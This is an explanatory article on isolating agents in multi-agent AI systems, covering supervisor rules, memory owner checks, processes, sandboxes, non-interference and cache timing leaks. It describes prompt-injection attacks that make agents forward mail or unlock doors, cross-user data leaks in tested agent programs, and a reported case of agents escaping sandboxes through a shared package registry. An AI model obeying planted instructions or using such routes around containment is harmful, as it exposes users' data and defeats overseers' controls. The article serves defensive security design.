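# Isolation levels for multi-agent AI systems and how to report containment claims

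## What does it mean to isolate one AI agent from another?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools, a memory and a task. In a multi-agent system, several agents share a task, a platform or some resource. A supervisor, which is ordinary software, starts the agents, passes their messages and enforces policy. Isolation is any mechanism that limits how one component can read, change or disrupt another. The supervisor alone can provide logical separation, which keeps each agent's context, memory and permissions apart under the rules of one shared program. Hard isolation places the boundary below the agent program, in the operating system, a hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer) or separate hardware.

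Most of the vocabulary of isolation is older than language models. Time-sharing computers had to keep one user's program away from another's data, and the definitions still come from research on that problem in the 1970s and 1980s. They fit agents a little awkwardly because an agent, unlike a conventional program with a fixed job, picks its next step based on whatever text it has just read, including text written by strangers.

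### Three agents and what they share

An assistant might have three agents: a reader that browses the web, a coder that writes and runs programs, and a mailer that holds the user's mail credential, the secret that lets software read and send mail in the user's name. If the user wants a chart of last month's electricity prices sent to a colleague, the reader finds the figures, the coder draws the chart, and the mailer sends it.

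In a simple build, these agents are barely separate. They may send their requests to the same model server, the machine that runs the language model. Such servers may keep shared context caches, which let them reuse work they have already done on a piece of text. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) notes that these caches cut costs but raise questions about separation between customers and about side channels, where timing or shared resources unintentionally reveal information.

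The agents may also share a context, which is the text the model reads at each step. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four widely used agent programs and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one context, where the output of one tool can influence the next. They studied tools inside a single agent, but the same problem arises when three agents write to one transcript.

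When agents share a memory store, the problem persists from one day to the next. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) cites an attack, MEXTRA, that uses only crafted queries to recover private exchanges between a user and an agent from the agent's memory. Agents can also share files, and if all three work in one folder, the coder can overwrite the reader's figures. They may share the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests for storage, memory and network access. They usually also share the network, any internal services on it, and the hardware, including the processor, caches, memory and disk.

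Agents can come to share credentials without anyone deciding that they should. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three command-line coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions. If a parent agent with access to the user's mail starts the reader agent, the reader agent may also have that access.

It also matters where the boundary runs. Li and colleagues observe that existing defences mostly sit between the agent program and its host, leaving the inside of the program unprotected. Strong isolation around the whole assistant keeps the coding agent off the user's laptop but doesn't keep it away from the mail agent.

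### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers distinguish three properties that a boundary can protect. Confidentiality, in the wording of the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011), means preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction. Availability means that those entitled to use a resource can do so when they need it. For the mailer, confidentiality means keeping the user's mail secret, integrity means sending only what the user wants sent, and availability means being able to send mail.

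A boundary can protect confidentiality, integrity or availability and leave the others exposed. Suppose the supervisor lets messages pass from the reader to the mailer but not back. The user's mail cannot reach the reader by that path, so confidentiality is fairly well protected. Integrity is still at risk because instructions from a hostile web page can reach the mailer and direct what it sends. If messages pass only from the mailer to the reader, the mailer is safe from web text but can leak private mail to an agent that talks to the open web. Neither arrangement protects availability, since the coder can still fill the machine's memory and stall every agent.

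The classical theory has separate rules for secrecy and trust, and a system can obey either one while breaking the other. As *SPA* (2026) summarises them, the Bell–LaPadula rule keeps sensitive data from destinations that aren't authorized to receive it, while the Biba rule keeps untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs.

The same split appears in everyday configuration. UT Austin's *OS isolation*, a set of lecture slides, describes a grader who runs a stranger's homework program. The program might steal the grader's keys, rewrite the tests so that it passes, or spawn copies of itself until nothing else can run. The first two outcomes depend on which folders and network connections the grader exposes, and the third depends on limits on memory and process count. The slides also show two launches of Docker, a common container tool. One exposes the host's entire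 file system to the program, while the other provides no network, read-only input and one gigabyte of memory. Both programs run "in a container", so the term alone conveys little about how isolated a program is.

### Who the boundary is meant to stop, and what has to work

A claim that two agents are isolated means little without a threat model, which states what needs protection, from whom, and what the attacker can do. For the mailer, the threat model might be that the credential and the user's mail need protection from anyone who can publish a web page but cannot log in to the machine. Pirch and colleagues assume roughly that attacker, but with full knowledge of the agent's source code and default settings. They also treat the language model as completely untrusted.

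The other half of the statement is the trusted computing base. The *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware and firmware, that enforce a security policy. This means everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) includes the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor (the component that permits or rejects each action). It excludes the model, which it treats as a possible attacker of everything in the base.

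The list of components a system trusts can be longer than one might expect. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, counts the Python interpreter, the storage system and the human operator when approving a request among its trusted parts. *Agentao* (2026), which describes another runtime, assumes that the operating system behaves as documented and states that the runtime offers no defence against a compromised kernel. Readers who know these dependencies can tell which failures would void the guarantee.

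The right boundary between agents depends on how they can cause harm. For example, a careless coder might delete the folder with the reader's figures while tidying the disk. Making the folder read-only would prevent this.

Hostile text, such as a page with hidden instructions to forward the user's mail, can mislead the reader agent into passing the request to the mailer agent. The attacker here acts through text and may never see how the system responds. The boundary between the two agents must stop harmful requests even when they look legitimate and come from an agent the mailer normally trusts.

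An agent that actively seeks a way out is the hardest to isolate. It can probe, read the error messages, and try something else. It can also cooperate with another agent through covert channels, which are paths not meant for communication that two willing parties can use to pass information. Agents can behave this way without an outside attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts how OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing their assigned tasks in internal training and evaluation with some model-level safeguards switched off.

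It can be hard to tell a careless agent from one that is trying to escape. An agent that treats a refusal as one more obstacle to finishing its job may start out careless and end up acting as if it were trying to escape. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the security policy should ignore motive and stop a prohibited action whatever its cause. That seems right for the policy, but it doesn't settle how strong the mechanism must be. A memory limit and a few read-only folders protect well against blunders, but not very well against an adversary that looks for bugs in the kernel.

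### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gives the oldest precise version of the worry. A customer runs a service, a program that someone else owns, on private data. Access controls can stop the service from reading anything beyond what the customer hands over, but they can't stop it from passing that data on to its owner. Lampson points out that a leak, unlike a wrong result, generally leaves no evidence. The confinement problem is how to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak data. In the assistant, the coder corresponds to the service and the user to the customer. The owner could be whoever wrote a hostile package that the coder has installed.

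Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels use anything the program can write and an outsider can later read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels carry information that the program has to produce anyway, such as the bill, which reaches the owner and can have data encoded in it. Covert channels were not intended for communication. For example, a program can send data, perhaps very slowly, by varying how much it computes, which changes the load on the machine in a way another program can measure.

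His first proposed remedy is total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program. He rejects this as impractical, because even routine requests to the supervisor (his term for the operating system) can leak information. He instead proposes that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined itself. The supervisor must then block each storage channel and control what goes into the others, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity. If this takes too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

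Lampson starts from the condition that a confined program must be memoryless, unable to keep anything from one call to the next, but most useful agents keep notes. He also doubts that there is any rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and modern agent platforms are much larger than the systems he was describing.

### Non-interference

Lampson's list of leaks comes with no test for whether it is complete. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives a definition that does not depend on a list. Under this definition, one group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second can see. This covers any difference the second group can observe, whether it arises through files, messages, bills or anything else.

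Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a version that works as a thought experiment. Take any sequence α of actions by all parties, and pick an observer v. Write purge(α, v) for the same sequence with every action deleted that comes from a party that must not influence v. Let do(α) be the state of the system after α. The system is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a that v might take next,

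output(do(α), a) = output(do(purge(α, v)), a)

In words, v gets the same answer whether or not the others ever acted.

Suppose the coder saves a file in an otherwise empty shared folder, and the mailer then lists the folder. If the coder's action is deleted, the mailer sees an empty list instead, so the coder interferes with the mailer. Giving each agent a private folder removes the difference for this pair of actions, but a proof of isolation has to cover all the actions the agents can take.

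It also has to cover everything the observer can notice, but the definition covers only what the model of the system includes. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output function contains all the information the system gives to users. If that function leaves out response time, the equation still holds even when a mailer receives information about the coder by running slowly whenever the coder is busy.

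*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes SEAgent, which keeps a separate context, memory and record of information flows for each user. The paper concludes that one user's actions cannot affect another user's execution state. This is close to non-interference for those three kinds of state, but it does not cover processor load or the model server's cache.

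### Why cooperation has to relax it

If the mailer must see the same thing whether or not the coder ever acted, it can never receive the coder's chart. Strict non-interference in both directions would only allow the two agents to run side by side on unrelated jobs, so any useful division of labour needs an exception.

Goguen and Meseguer had already proposed letting two groups communicate only through a named channel. Deleting everything the coder did outside that channel should not change what the mailer sees. Rushby reports that Goguen and Meseguer's original treatment was incorrect when information must pass through an intermediary, and credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory one. His standard example is an encryption device. Plain messages enter on a red side and leave for the network on a black side, and the only routes between the two go through the encryption unit or a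 bypass for address headers. An action on the red side may affect the black side only if one of those two components acts in between.

For the assistant, the intermediary would be a checker in the supervisor, and the policy would be that the coder may affect the mailer only through the checker. A system can be shown to provide this guarantee. But Rushby leaves what the intermediaries must do as a separate problem. The policy would still hold if the checker passed along a chart with a caption containing an instruction for the mailer to copy in a stranger.

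Declassification is an exception to secrecy that releases selected secret information, as when the mailer gives the reader a meeting's city so that it can look up trains. Endorsement is an exception for trust that lets selected untrusted data count as trustworthy for one purpose, as when the mailer accepts a chart based on figures from the web. *MNC* (2026) treats private communication between agents as declassification and tries to disclose only what the task needs, which here means the city and not the whole email. It also evaluates cumulative leakage separately from leakage in a single message, which is sensible when agents exchange hundreds of small facts. Once a message has arrived, though, the sender's boundary no longer controls it, and *Agent libOS* states that it cannot stop a trusted recipient from forwarding what it has received.

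### Isolation and containment

Isolation is a mechanism, whereas containment is an outcome in which the agent's effects stay within stated limits. People often use the words interchangeably, which causes problems because either can be present without the other.

In the OpenAI case, the agents were isolated but not contained. They ran in separate sandboxes with restrictions on direct network connections. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, every sandbox could reach a shared package registry, a service from which programs download software components, and the agents used it to communicate across runs and send requests to the internet.

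Conversely, a limit can hold even when the agents are poorly isolated from each other. The assistant's three agents could share one process, context and folder, while the mail provider issues a credential that can only create drafts, which the user sends by hand. The limit "no mail leaves without the user" can still hold because the provider enforces it somewhere the agents cannot reach. It does not restrict the agents' other effects, such as what the coder uploads.

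Whether isolation helps contain an agent therefore depends partly on who enforces the boundary. Courses differ in how they divide the levels. Stanford's *Isolation*, a lecture in its computer security course, treats containers as a form of process isolation, while UT Austin gives them a separate level below virtual machines. The table below separates processes from containers because agent developers usually choose between them. Its order is meant to make the levels easier to explain and is neither an official standard nor a scheme for grading them.

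| Isolation level | Who enforces the boundary |
|---|---|
| Logical | The supervisor program that the agents share |
| Process | The operating system's kernel |
| Container | The same kernel, with a separate view of the system for each container |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, with support from the processor |
| Separate hardware | The physical gap between machines, and whoever controls the links across it |

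## What does logical separation inside one system protect?

Under logical separation, the reader, the coder and the mailer are three sets of records inside one running program. The supervisor keeps a transcript for each agent, sends one transcript at a time to the language model, and decides what to do with the text that comes back. Because the operating system runs all of this as a single program, only the rules in the supervisor's code keep the agents separate.

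### How the supervisor keeps agents apart

Separate context windows are the simplest mechanism. A language model works from the text it receives with each call, so if the supervisor builds the mailer's prompt from the mailer's transcript alone, a web page that the reader opened can't enter the mailer's context. But Pirch and colleagues describe agent programs that assemble each prompt from the agent's identity file, long-term memory, session history, and descriptions of its tools and skills (add-ons that hold written instructions and sometimes code). If the reader can edit any of these that the mailer's prompt includes, text from the web page can still reach the mailer.

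Every memory entry needs an owner. The supervisor can give each agent its own store, or keep one store and label each entry with the user and agent it belongs to.

Tool permissions work because a model can only produce text. When the mailer "sends an email", the model writes a structured request with a tool's name and some arguments, and the supervisor parses it and carries it out. The supervisor can therefore keep a table of which agent may use which tool and refuse all other requests. It has to refuse them at the moment of execution, because the model could still write the mail tool's name even if the reader's prompt left it out. An instruction in the prompt not to use the tool is weaker still. Pirch and colleagues point out that such guidance acts only through the model, so later text can override it.

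Routing rules, which limit which agents can message each other, can block attacks that per-agent permissions allow. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* demonstrates such an attack on AIOS-AutoGen, a platform where agents broadcast messages to one another. A search agent from an untrusted source had no tool for unlocking doors, but it asked for the front door to be opened, and a smart-lock agent with that tool opened it. Both agents stayed within their own permissions.

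SEAgent, the defence the paper proposes, handles this by recording each round of work as a graph. The nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and an edge marks information passing from one to another. Each rule specifies a path and a response. One of the paper's rules denies any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many agents lie between. If the reader were marked as unverified, this rule would stop a request that travels from the reader through the mailer to the send button.

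Rules of this kind depend on labels that someone has to assign. The paper compares a language model's labels for 80 tools with human labels. Agreement on sensitivity was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model rated a tool for opening web addresses as low in sensitivity, while people rated it moderate. The low rating would leave the tool outside the rule just described, and SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches.

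A rule can also block legitimate actions. Another rule in the paper blocks email whenever highly sensitive personal data has flowed towards the sending tool. If the tool that reads the inbox carries the label for such data, the mailer can no longer read a message and reply to it. The operator would have to write an exception or have SEAgent ask the user each time.

### One memory lookup by the mailer

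Suppose the user says "send the chart to Ana" and the mailer needs Ana's address. The model, working from the mailer's transcript, writes a request to search memory for it. That request is only text, and it might even claim to come from another agent. A sound supervisor ignores the claim. It started this turn itself, so it takes the user u and the agent a from its own session record. It then searches the store M for the query q:

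lookup(u, a, q) = { m in M : owner(m) = (u, a) and m matches q }

The condition owner(m) = (u, a) is the owner check. The supervisor must apply it before adding any entry to the mailer's context, because once the model has read a stranger's address, the supervisor can ask it to disregard the address but can't enforce that. A careful supervisor also checks the owner of what the store returns, in case the result is for a different query. It appends Ana's address to the transcript and calls the model again only after this check.

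The check depends on correct labels, which the supervisor writes when it saves each entry. If the supervisor saves one of the coder's notes under the mailer's name, the lookup will work as designed and still return the wrong note.

SEAgent achieves the same result in a different way. It gives each agent a separate dictionary of entries (k, c, v), where k is a number, c is the content and v is the user, tool or database it came from. For each new query, a language model reserved for memory receives the query and the dictionary and returns a set of numbers. Ordinary code then copies the entries with those numbers into the agent's context.

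Here the code checks the owner before the memory model runs, by passing it the right dictionary. A hostile entry might cause the memory model to pick useless or harmful numbers, but those numbers can only point into that dictionary. The code also updates the graph of information flows, adding an edge from each source v to the agent. If the mailer recalls something that a web tool returned last week, the path rules still treat it as text from the web.

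### What has to be true for the separation to hold

If the shared program applies its checks correctly on every path and no agent can run code inside it, logical separation guarantees that each agent's context, memory and permissions stay apart except where the rules connect them. The guarantee doesn't cover the instructions in a permitted message to the mailer.

Checking permissions on every path is hard, and even a reasonable design can miss one. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence, puts each tool in a compartment with its own language model and has a central planner assign the work. Most of its paths had a check, but *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* reports that it used an extra, unnamed compartment for intermediate steps and didn't check permissions properly there. When the researchers planted instructions in documents that a compartment retrieved, between 3.3%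 and 5.9% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the kind of harm.

If the coder's programs run inside the supervisor's own process, logical separation no longer protects confidentiality, integrity or availability. This happens when a supervisor written in Python passes the coder's code to its own interpreter. In that process the owner check is a function, the permission table is a variable and the mail credential is a string. The coder's code can read the string, change the table or replace the function without ever calling the lookup. A crash in the coder's program also takes down the other two agents.

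Pirch and colleagues write that many agents of the type they studied keep the model, the core loop, tool execution, memory management and file access in one trust domain within the application. Running the coder's program as a separate process changes little if it uses the same user account and can access the same files, which probably include the memory store and the logs. In three of the four agents Pirch and colleagues tested, code bundled with a skill could overwrite the agent's memory. The test didn't apply to the fourth.

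In an intermediate arrangement, the supervisor runs code through an interpreter that limits what the code can touch. IronClaw, one of the four, runs some of its tools in WebAssembly, a code format that confines a program to its own block of memory. Those tools can reach only the agent's working folder and an approved list of web addresses. The separation then also depends on the interpreter working correctly, and processor side channels can still expose memory within one process. The arrangement doesn't cover tools that IronClaw reaches by other routes.

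How much this matters depends on the threat model. Logical separation still helps against a careless coder, because a program that charts electricity prices is very unlikely to rewrite a permission table by accident. But if the coder installs a hostile package, the separation between the coder and the mailer is no longer guaranteed, and the package's author has the mailer's authority.

### SEAgent's claim about users

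The three agents serve one user, but many systems serve thousands from the same program. For each user u, SEAgent keeps a separate tuple:

S_u = (C_u, T_u, R_u, G_u, M_u)

C_u holds the agents' contexts, T_u the actions they requested, R_u the tool responses, G_u the graph of information flows (the paper's "System View") and M_u the memory. The paper claims that this separation guarantees non-interference between users and effectively eliminates the risk that one user's injected instructions contaminate another's session.

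It argues that nothing a second user does can change the outputs, because nothing belonging to that user is among the inputs. The language model generates T_u and R_u from C_u and M_u alone, and SEAgent builds G_u from T_u and M_u alone.

The problem is how the paper defines R_u. The main text defines R as the agents' own replies, and the argument holds for those. But the appendix that makes the claim about users defines R_u as tool responses, which depend on whatever the tool reads. If two users share a calendar, folder or database, it can carry information from one tuple to the other even though the tuples stay separate.

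The paper's smart-home example contains such a path. A guest leaves a message with one tool, and the owner's agent reads it with another. By Rushby's test, the guest interferes with the owner, because deleting the guest's action changes what the owner's agent receives. An experiment on CaMeL, another defence, shows the damage such interference can do. The owner asked the agent to let in her daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. Text that an attacker had added to the message replaced the ID, and the agent gave the attacker access to the house. If the same attack were made against SEAgent, the path rules would have to stop it, since the separate tuples would have no effect on it.

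The claim also depends on the paper's assumptions that tools come from a trusted source and that an attacker cannot interfere with the running program. These assumptions are fair for a study of natural-language attacks, but they do not hold for a user whose coder can run code inside the supervisor.

The researchers also did not test cross-user attacks, because they held that the design already rules them out. Their results against other attacks are good. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. This is evidence for the path rules but has little bearing on whether users can affect each other.

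A narrower, defensible claim would be that one user's actions can reach another user's context, memory or flow graph only through tools and data that both users can access, provided that the runtime is correct and runs no user code.

### What four agent programs did when tested

SEAgent is a research design, but Pirch and colleagues studied software that many people had already installed. They sorted open-source agents into four groups and chose the project with the most GitHub stars from each: OpenClaw as the full-featured original, IronClaw as a version built for security, Nanobot as a minimal one, and NemoClaw as a wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox.

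They found no attempt in any of the four to isolate one task from another inside the shared context. Some separation occurs by accident when that context fills up and the program summarises it.

Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset to a clean snapshot before every run. Most settings were the recommended defaults. To judge whether an attack had worked, the researchers used a monitoring tool called eBPF rather than the agent's own account. They tracked file writes, network traffic and other events from inside the operating system's kernel, and followed every program the agent started. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts, so the results show that a leak is possible but give little indication of how often it would happen.

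| Test of separation | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user obtains another's data | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| One user alters another's data | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |
| One skill reads another skill's data | Succeeded | Not applicable | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| A skill alters the agent's memory | Succeeded | Not applicable | Succeeded | Succeeded |
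| One user lists the agent's other contacts | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |

NemoClaw's sandbox made no difference to the result in the top row, because the sandbox surrounds the whole agent, including both users' data.

These runs used an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B. With GPT-5.5 instead, IronClaw no longer revealed the other user's secret in full, because the model read the data but redacted the secret in its answer. The supervisor had already let the data through, so the protection in that run came from the model's redaction. GPT-5.5 inside OpenClaw gave the data away.

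All four agents in the study accept messages from several people over chat services, and ordinary users keep the default settings. The objection that an OpenClaw-style agent is a personal assistant, and so the wrong tool to share with strangers, has some merit. The researchers also accept that an expert could configure the agents more strictly. But the study suggests only a modest fix, which is to give each person a separate session cache and tool workspace.

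### Two leaks that needed no attacker

Owner checks fail even in well-run services. ChatGPT's failed on March 20, 2023, and OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains the failure in unusual detail.

OpenAI's servers kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, and reached it through a pool of shared connections. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. Usually this caused an error. Sometimes the leftover data matched the expected type and looked valid, so the server sent one user's information to another. The bug was in an open-source library, and it began causing problems when a change OpenAI made to its server caused a burst of cancellations.

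Some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. Billing details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, may also have been exposed for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during one nine-hour window. OpenAI believed that extremely few people's data actually reached someone else. It fixed the library and added a check that data returned by the cache belongs to the user who requested it. The equivalent in the mailer's lookup is the check on the returned entry, which can look redundant but guards against this kind of failure.

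Asana, which makes project-management software, had a different failure in 2025. On May 1 it released a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI programs connect to outside tools and data. The server had a bug that could show one organisation's data to users in another. Asana found the bug on June 4 and took the server down. In a notice quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana said the exposure did not result from a hack. UpGuard also reports no indication that anyone had viewed the data. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that Asana told BleepingComputer the bug affected about 1,000 of its more than 130,000 paying customers.

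According to an editor's comment in SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), users could reach the types of data they were allowed to see, but from other customers. So the server checked permissions but did not fully check which customer owned the data. The two checks are easy to confuse in code, and a developer who tests with only one organisation's account will never see the difference.

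Asana took about five weeks to notice the leak. Lampson remarked that a leak leaves less evidence than a wrong result, and here every answer the server gave would have looked normal.

### Timing leaks from a shared prompt cache

A prompt cache can leak even when every owner check works. It stores the intermediate results of processing a prompt, whereas the cache in the ChatGPT incident stored facts about users. Before a language model writes its first word, the server must process the whole prompt, which takes noticeable time when the prompt is long. If a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server reuses the stored results for that text and starts answering sooner. Agents benefit a lot because they resend the same long instructions at every step.

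If all users share the cache, the speed of an answer depends partly on what other people have sent. A user who submits some text and gets an unusually quick first word can infer that the server probably processed the same opening text recently. The user sees no stored text and learns only whether a guess was probably right. That makes it hard to extract a letter whose contents are unknown, but easier to find out which of a few known documents a competitor is working on. Busy servers and slow networks make the timing less reliable, and repeating the measurement doesn't help much because the guess itself enters the cache.

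Non-interference catches this leak only if response time counts as part of the output, and SEAgent's separate tuples don't close it.

The direct remedy is to make the owner part of the cache's key, so the server reuses results only within one user's or one organisation's requests. The server then has to process popular public text again for each of them, which costs money. A provider can recover some of that cost by sharing results only for text that contains nothing private, such as its own standard instructions. It could also delay quick answers until they take as long as slow ones, but users would then lose the speed they wanted from the cache.

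A key that identifies only the user doesn't separate the three agents, because they all work for the same person. If the coder's programs can call the model and time its answers, the coder could still test guesses about the mailer's prompts. Preventing this requires a key that also identifies the agent.

### Preventing accidental mixing

Most mixing of information between agents is accidental. A supervisor that puts everything into one transcript will eventually show the user's private mail to the agent that browses the web. Separate contexts and owned memory prevent this without new hardware or a second copy of anything.

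SEAgent added little overhead in its multi-agent tests. Checking the rules took about 6 milliseconds on average in a travel-booking scenario and 3 in a mortgage scenario. The system also used 32% and 39% fewer tokens (units of text a model processes) than a baseline in which agents kept their full history, because each agent read only the memories it needed. However, SEAgent cleared the agents' contexts between rounds, and the simulated users had to send more messages, 3.13 per task instead of 2.67 in the travel scenario. SEAgent performed worse on a benchmark of short conversations, where the share of correct tool calls fell from 73% to 68% and the extra memory step made single-tool tasks take about three times as long.

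SEAgent raised only two false alarms in tests on harmless tasks. Both occurred when an agent had consulted Wikipedia, which carried the label for unfiltered text, and then tried to save a health record or book an appointment.

Logical rules can also be much more specific than those an operating system enforces. An operating system can stop a program from connecting to the mail server, but it doesn't keep track of colleagues, charts or tasks. The supervisor has records of all three, so it can let the mailer attach only files that the coder produced for the current request, send them only to addresses in the user's contacts, and ask the user about any other recipient.

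## What do separate processes and containers add?

The supervisor's rules hold only while no agent can run code inside the supervisor. Running each agent in a separate process meets that condition, because the processor and the kernel prevent the coder's programs from accessing the memory that holds the mail credential.

### How the kernel keeps processes apart

A process is a running program and the memory the kernel has given it. Programs use virtual addresses, which the memory management unit, a part of the processor, translates into physical addresses through a table that only the kernel can change. Each process has its own table, so the same virtual address in the coder and the mailer leads to different physical memory, and nothing in the coder's table leads to the mailer's private data. If the coder uses an address that its table doesn't list, the processor interrupts it and the kernel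 normally ends the process.

A bug in the coder therefore can't overwrite the mailer's memory, and a crash leaves the other two agents running. But a program can affect more than memory. To open a file, start another program or connect to a network, it has to make a system call, a request to the kernel. According to Stanford's lecture, a program can't do lasting damage to the host without one, so system calls are an obvious place for further limits.

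### Limits on the coder

Linux has several mechanisms for limiting a process, and each covers something the others leave open.

| Mechanism | What it restricts | A possible setting for the coder |
|---|---|---|
| User account | Which files and processes the program has rights over | An account that owns only the coder's working folder |
| System-call filter | Which kinds of request the program can make | No debugging of other processes, no changes to the kernel |
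| File-access rules | Which folders the program can read or write | Read the reader's figures, write only to the working folder |
| Namespaces | Which processes, folders and network connections the program can see | Its own process list and no network |
| Resource limits | How much memory, processor time and how many processes it can use | One gigabyte and twenty processes |

User accounts separate programs only coarsely. The kernel gives a program every right its account has, so a coding agent that runs under the user's own account can read the user's saved keys. Linux also has a debugging interface, ptrace, that lets one process inspect the memory of another under the same account unless the system's settings forbid it. Separate memory tables may therefore not stop a coding agent from reading the memory of a mail agent that shares its account.

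In early system-call filters, a monitor process approved each call. Stanford's lecture describes how a second process could change what an approved file name referred to before the call ran. Linux's current filter, seccomp-bpf, runs inside the kernel. A program can't remove the filter after installing it, and every program it starts inherits the filter. The filter can check the type of call and its raw arguments, but it receives a file name only as a memory address, so it can block all file opening but can't tell one file from another. File-access rules such as Linux's Landlock can restrict access to particular files because the kernel applies them to the file it is actually opening.

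Namespaces isolate a process by leaving resources out of its environment. For example, a process in a network namespace with no connections has nothing to send data through, whatever address it tries. Resource limits protect availability, which the other mechanisms mostly do not protect.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that combines Landlock, seccomp and a small supervisor, and that developers can run without administrator rights. It can split a job into stages with different limits and connect them by one-way channels called pipes. In the assistant, the reader could have network access but none of the user's files, and the coder could have the figures but no network access. The kernel enforces this split but doesn't check what goes through the pipe, and Wang and Zheng acknowledge that a compromised stage can still shape the data that the next one receives.

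Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, including reads outside the permitted folders, connections to unlisted hosts and attempts to start too many processes. All ten came out as the policy required. This is good evidence that the rules work as written, but the checks didn't include an adversary looking for a gap between the rules. The resource limits depend on the tool's supervisor counting requests for memory. Wang and Zheng consider these limits adequate for buggy code, but recommend control groups, the kernel's own mechanism, against a program that is trying to exhaust the machine's resources.

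The trusted computing base consists of the kernel, Sandlock's supervisor, the agent program that uses Sandlock, and the processor. Kernel bugs and side channels are outside the threat model. Sandlock takes about 5 milliseconds to start a command and causes no measurable loss of throughput on Redis, a common data store. Rules about specific network hosts add more overhead because the supervisor has to handle each message. With such rules, a small exchange between two confined programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The developers made these measurements themselves on one workstation, but even a tenfold error would hardly matter to an agent that waits seconds for its language model.

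### Quine: each agent as a process

Sandlock confines the commands that an agent runs. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) goes further and makes every agent an operating-system process. The agent receives its task as a command-line argument, reads its material from standard input, and writes its result to standard output. Error messages go to a separate channel, and an exit code indicates success or failure. An agent delegates by starting a child process. When its context fills up, it can save notes and replace itself with a fresh copy that has the same task. The language model runs elsewhere, behind a provider's interface, and keeps nothing between calls.

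The assistant fits this design easily. Ordinary shell commands can pass the reader's output to the coder without a special messaging system. Each agent's working context sits in its own address space, and the operator can limit or stop one agent with existing process tools.

Quine also puts the task in the model's system prompt and keeps the material out of it, which Ke suggests may reduce some kinds of prompt manipulation. Ke is right not to claim a complete security guarantee, because the model still reads both as text.

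Agents in separate processes still share the kernel, the network and usually the model provider. They also share the file system unless the operator adds namespaces. Each child process receives a copy of its parent's environment variables, the named settings in which programs often keep credentials. If the parent has the mail credential there, the reader and the coder get it too, much as the sub-agents that Li and colleagues tested inherited their parents' permissions. A child process also normally runs under its parent's user account. Ke writes that two agents can't read each other's memory without an explicit arrangement such as shared memory or files, but debugging access under a common account may be an exception.

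Ke argues that kernel enforcement limits even adversarial agents, including those that try to start endless processes or use the network without permission. The kernel can stop both, but an ordinary process has network access by default, and the filters and limits do nothing until someone configures them. Quine's trusted computing base therefore includes this configuration as well as the kernel and the runtime.

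Ke's trial runs tested whether the design works and didn't include attacks. In one, an agent with too few steps to search 1,000 files by itself started helpers, some of which started their own, for 36 sessions in total. The agents coordinated through the shared file system, which was useful in the trial but would let one agent alter another's work in a hostile setting.

### Sandboxes inside one process

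Running programs in separate processes slows them down when they exchange many small messages, because the processor has to switch address spaces each time. In-process sandboxes avoid these switches by confining a program within an address space that it shares with others.

Stanford's lecture explains the classic technique, software fault isolation, which dates from 1993. It divides a process's memory into segments and gives each program its own. A compiler then adds a guard before every instruction that could reach outside, such as a read, a write or a jump. The fastest version of the guard doesn't test whether the address a is allowed. It replaces the address with

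a′ = (a AND m) OR s

where m clears the part of the address that selects a segment and s fills in the program's own segment. Whatever a was, a′ lies inside. A stray write then damages only the program that made it. Other guards prevent a program from jumping over the check. The lecture gives a slowdown of 4% for one video player, on a design for older processors, so the number is a poor guide to current systems.

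WebAssembly, the format that confines some of IronClaw's tools, uses a similar idea. A program can call only the outside functions that the host program supplies. The trusted computing base includes the compiler or runtime that adds the checks, those outside functions, and the rest of the host process. If all of these work correctly, the coder's program can't overwrite the supervisor's permission table or call the mail tool directly.

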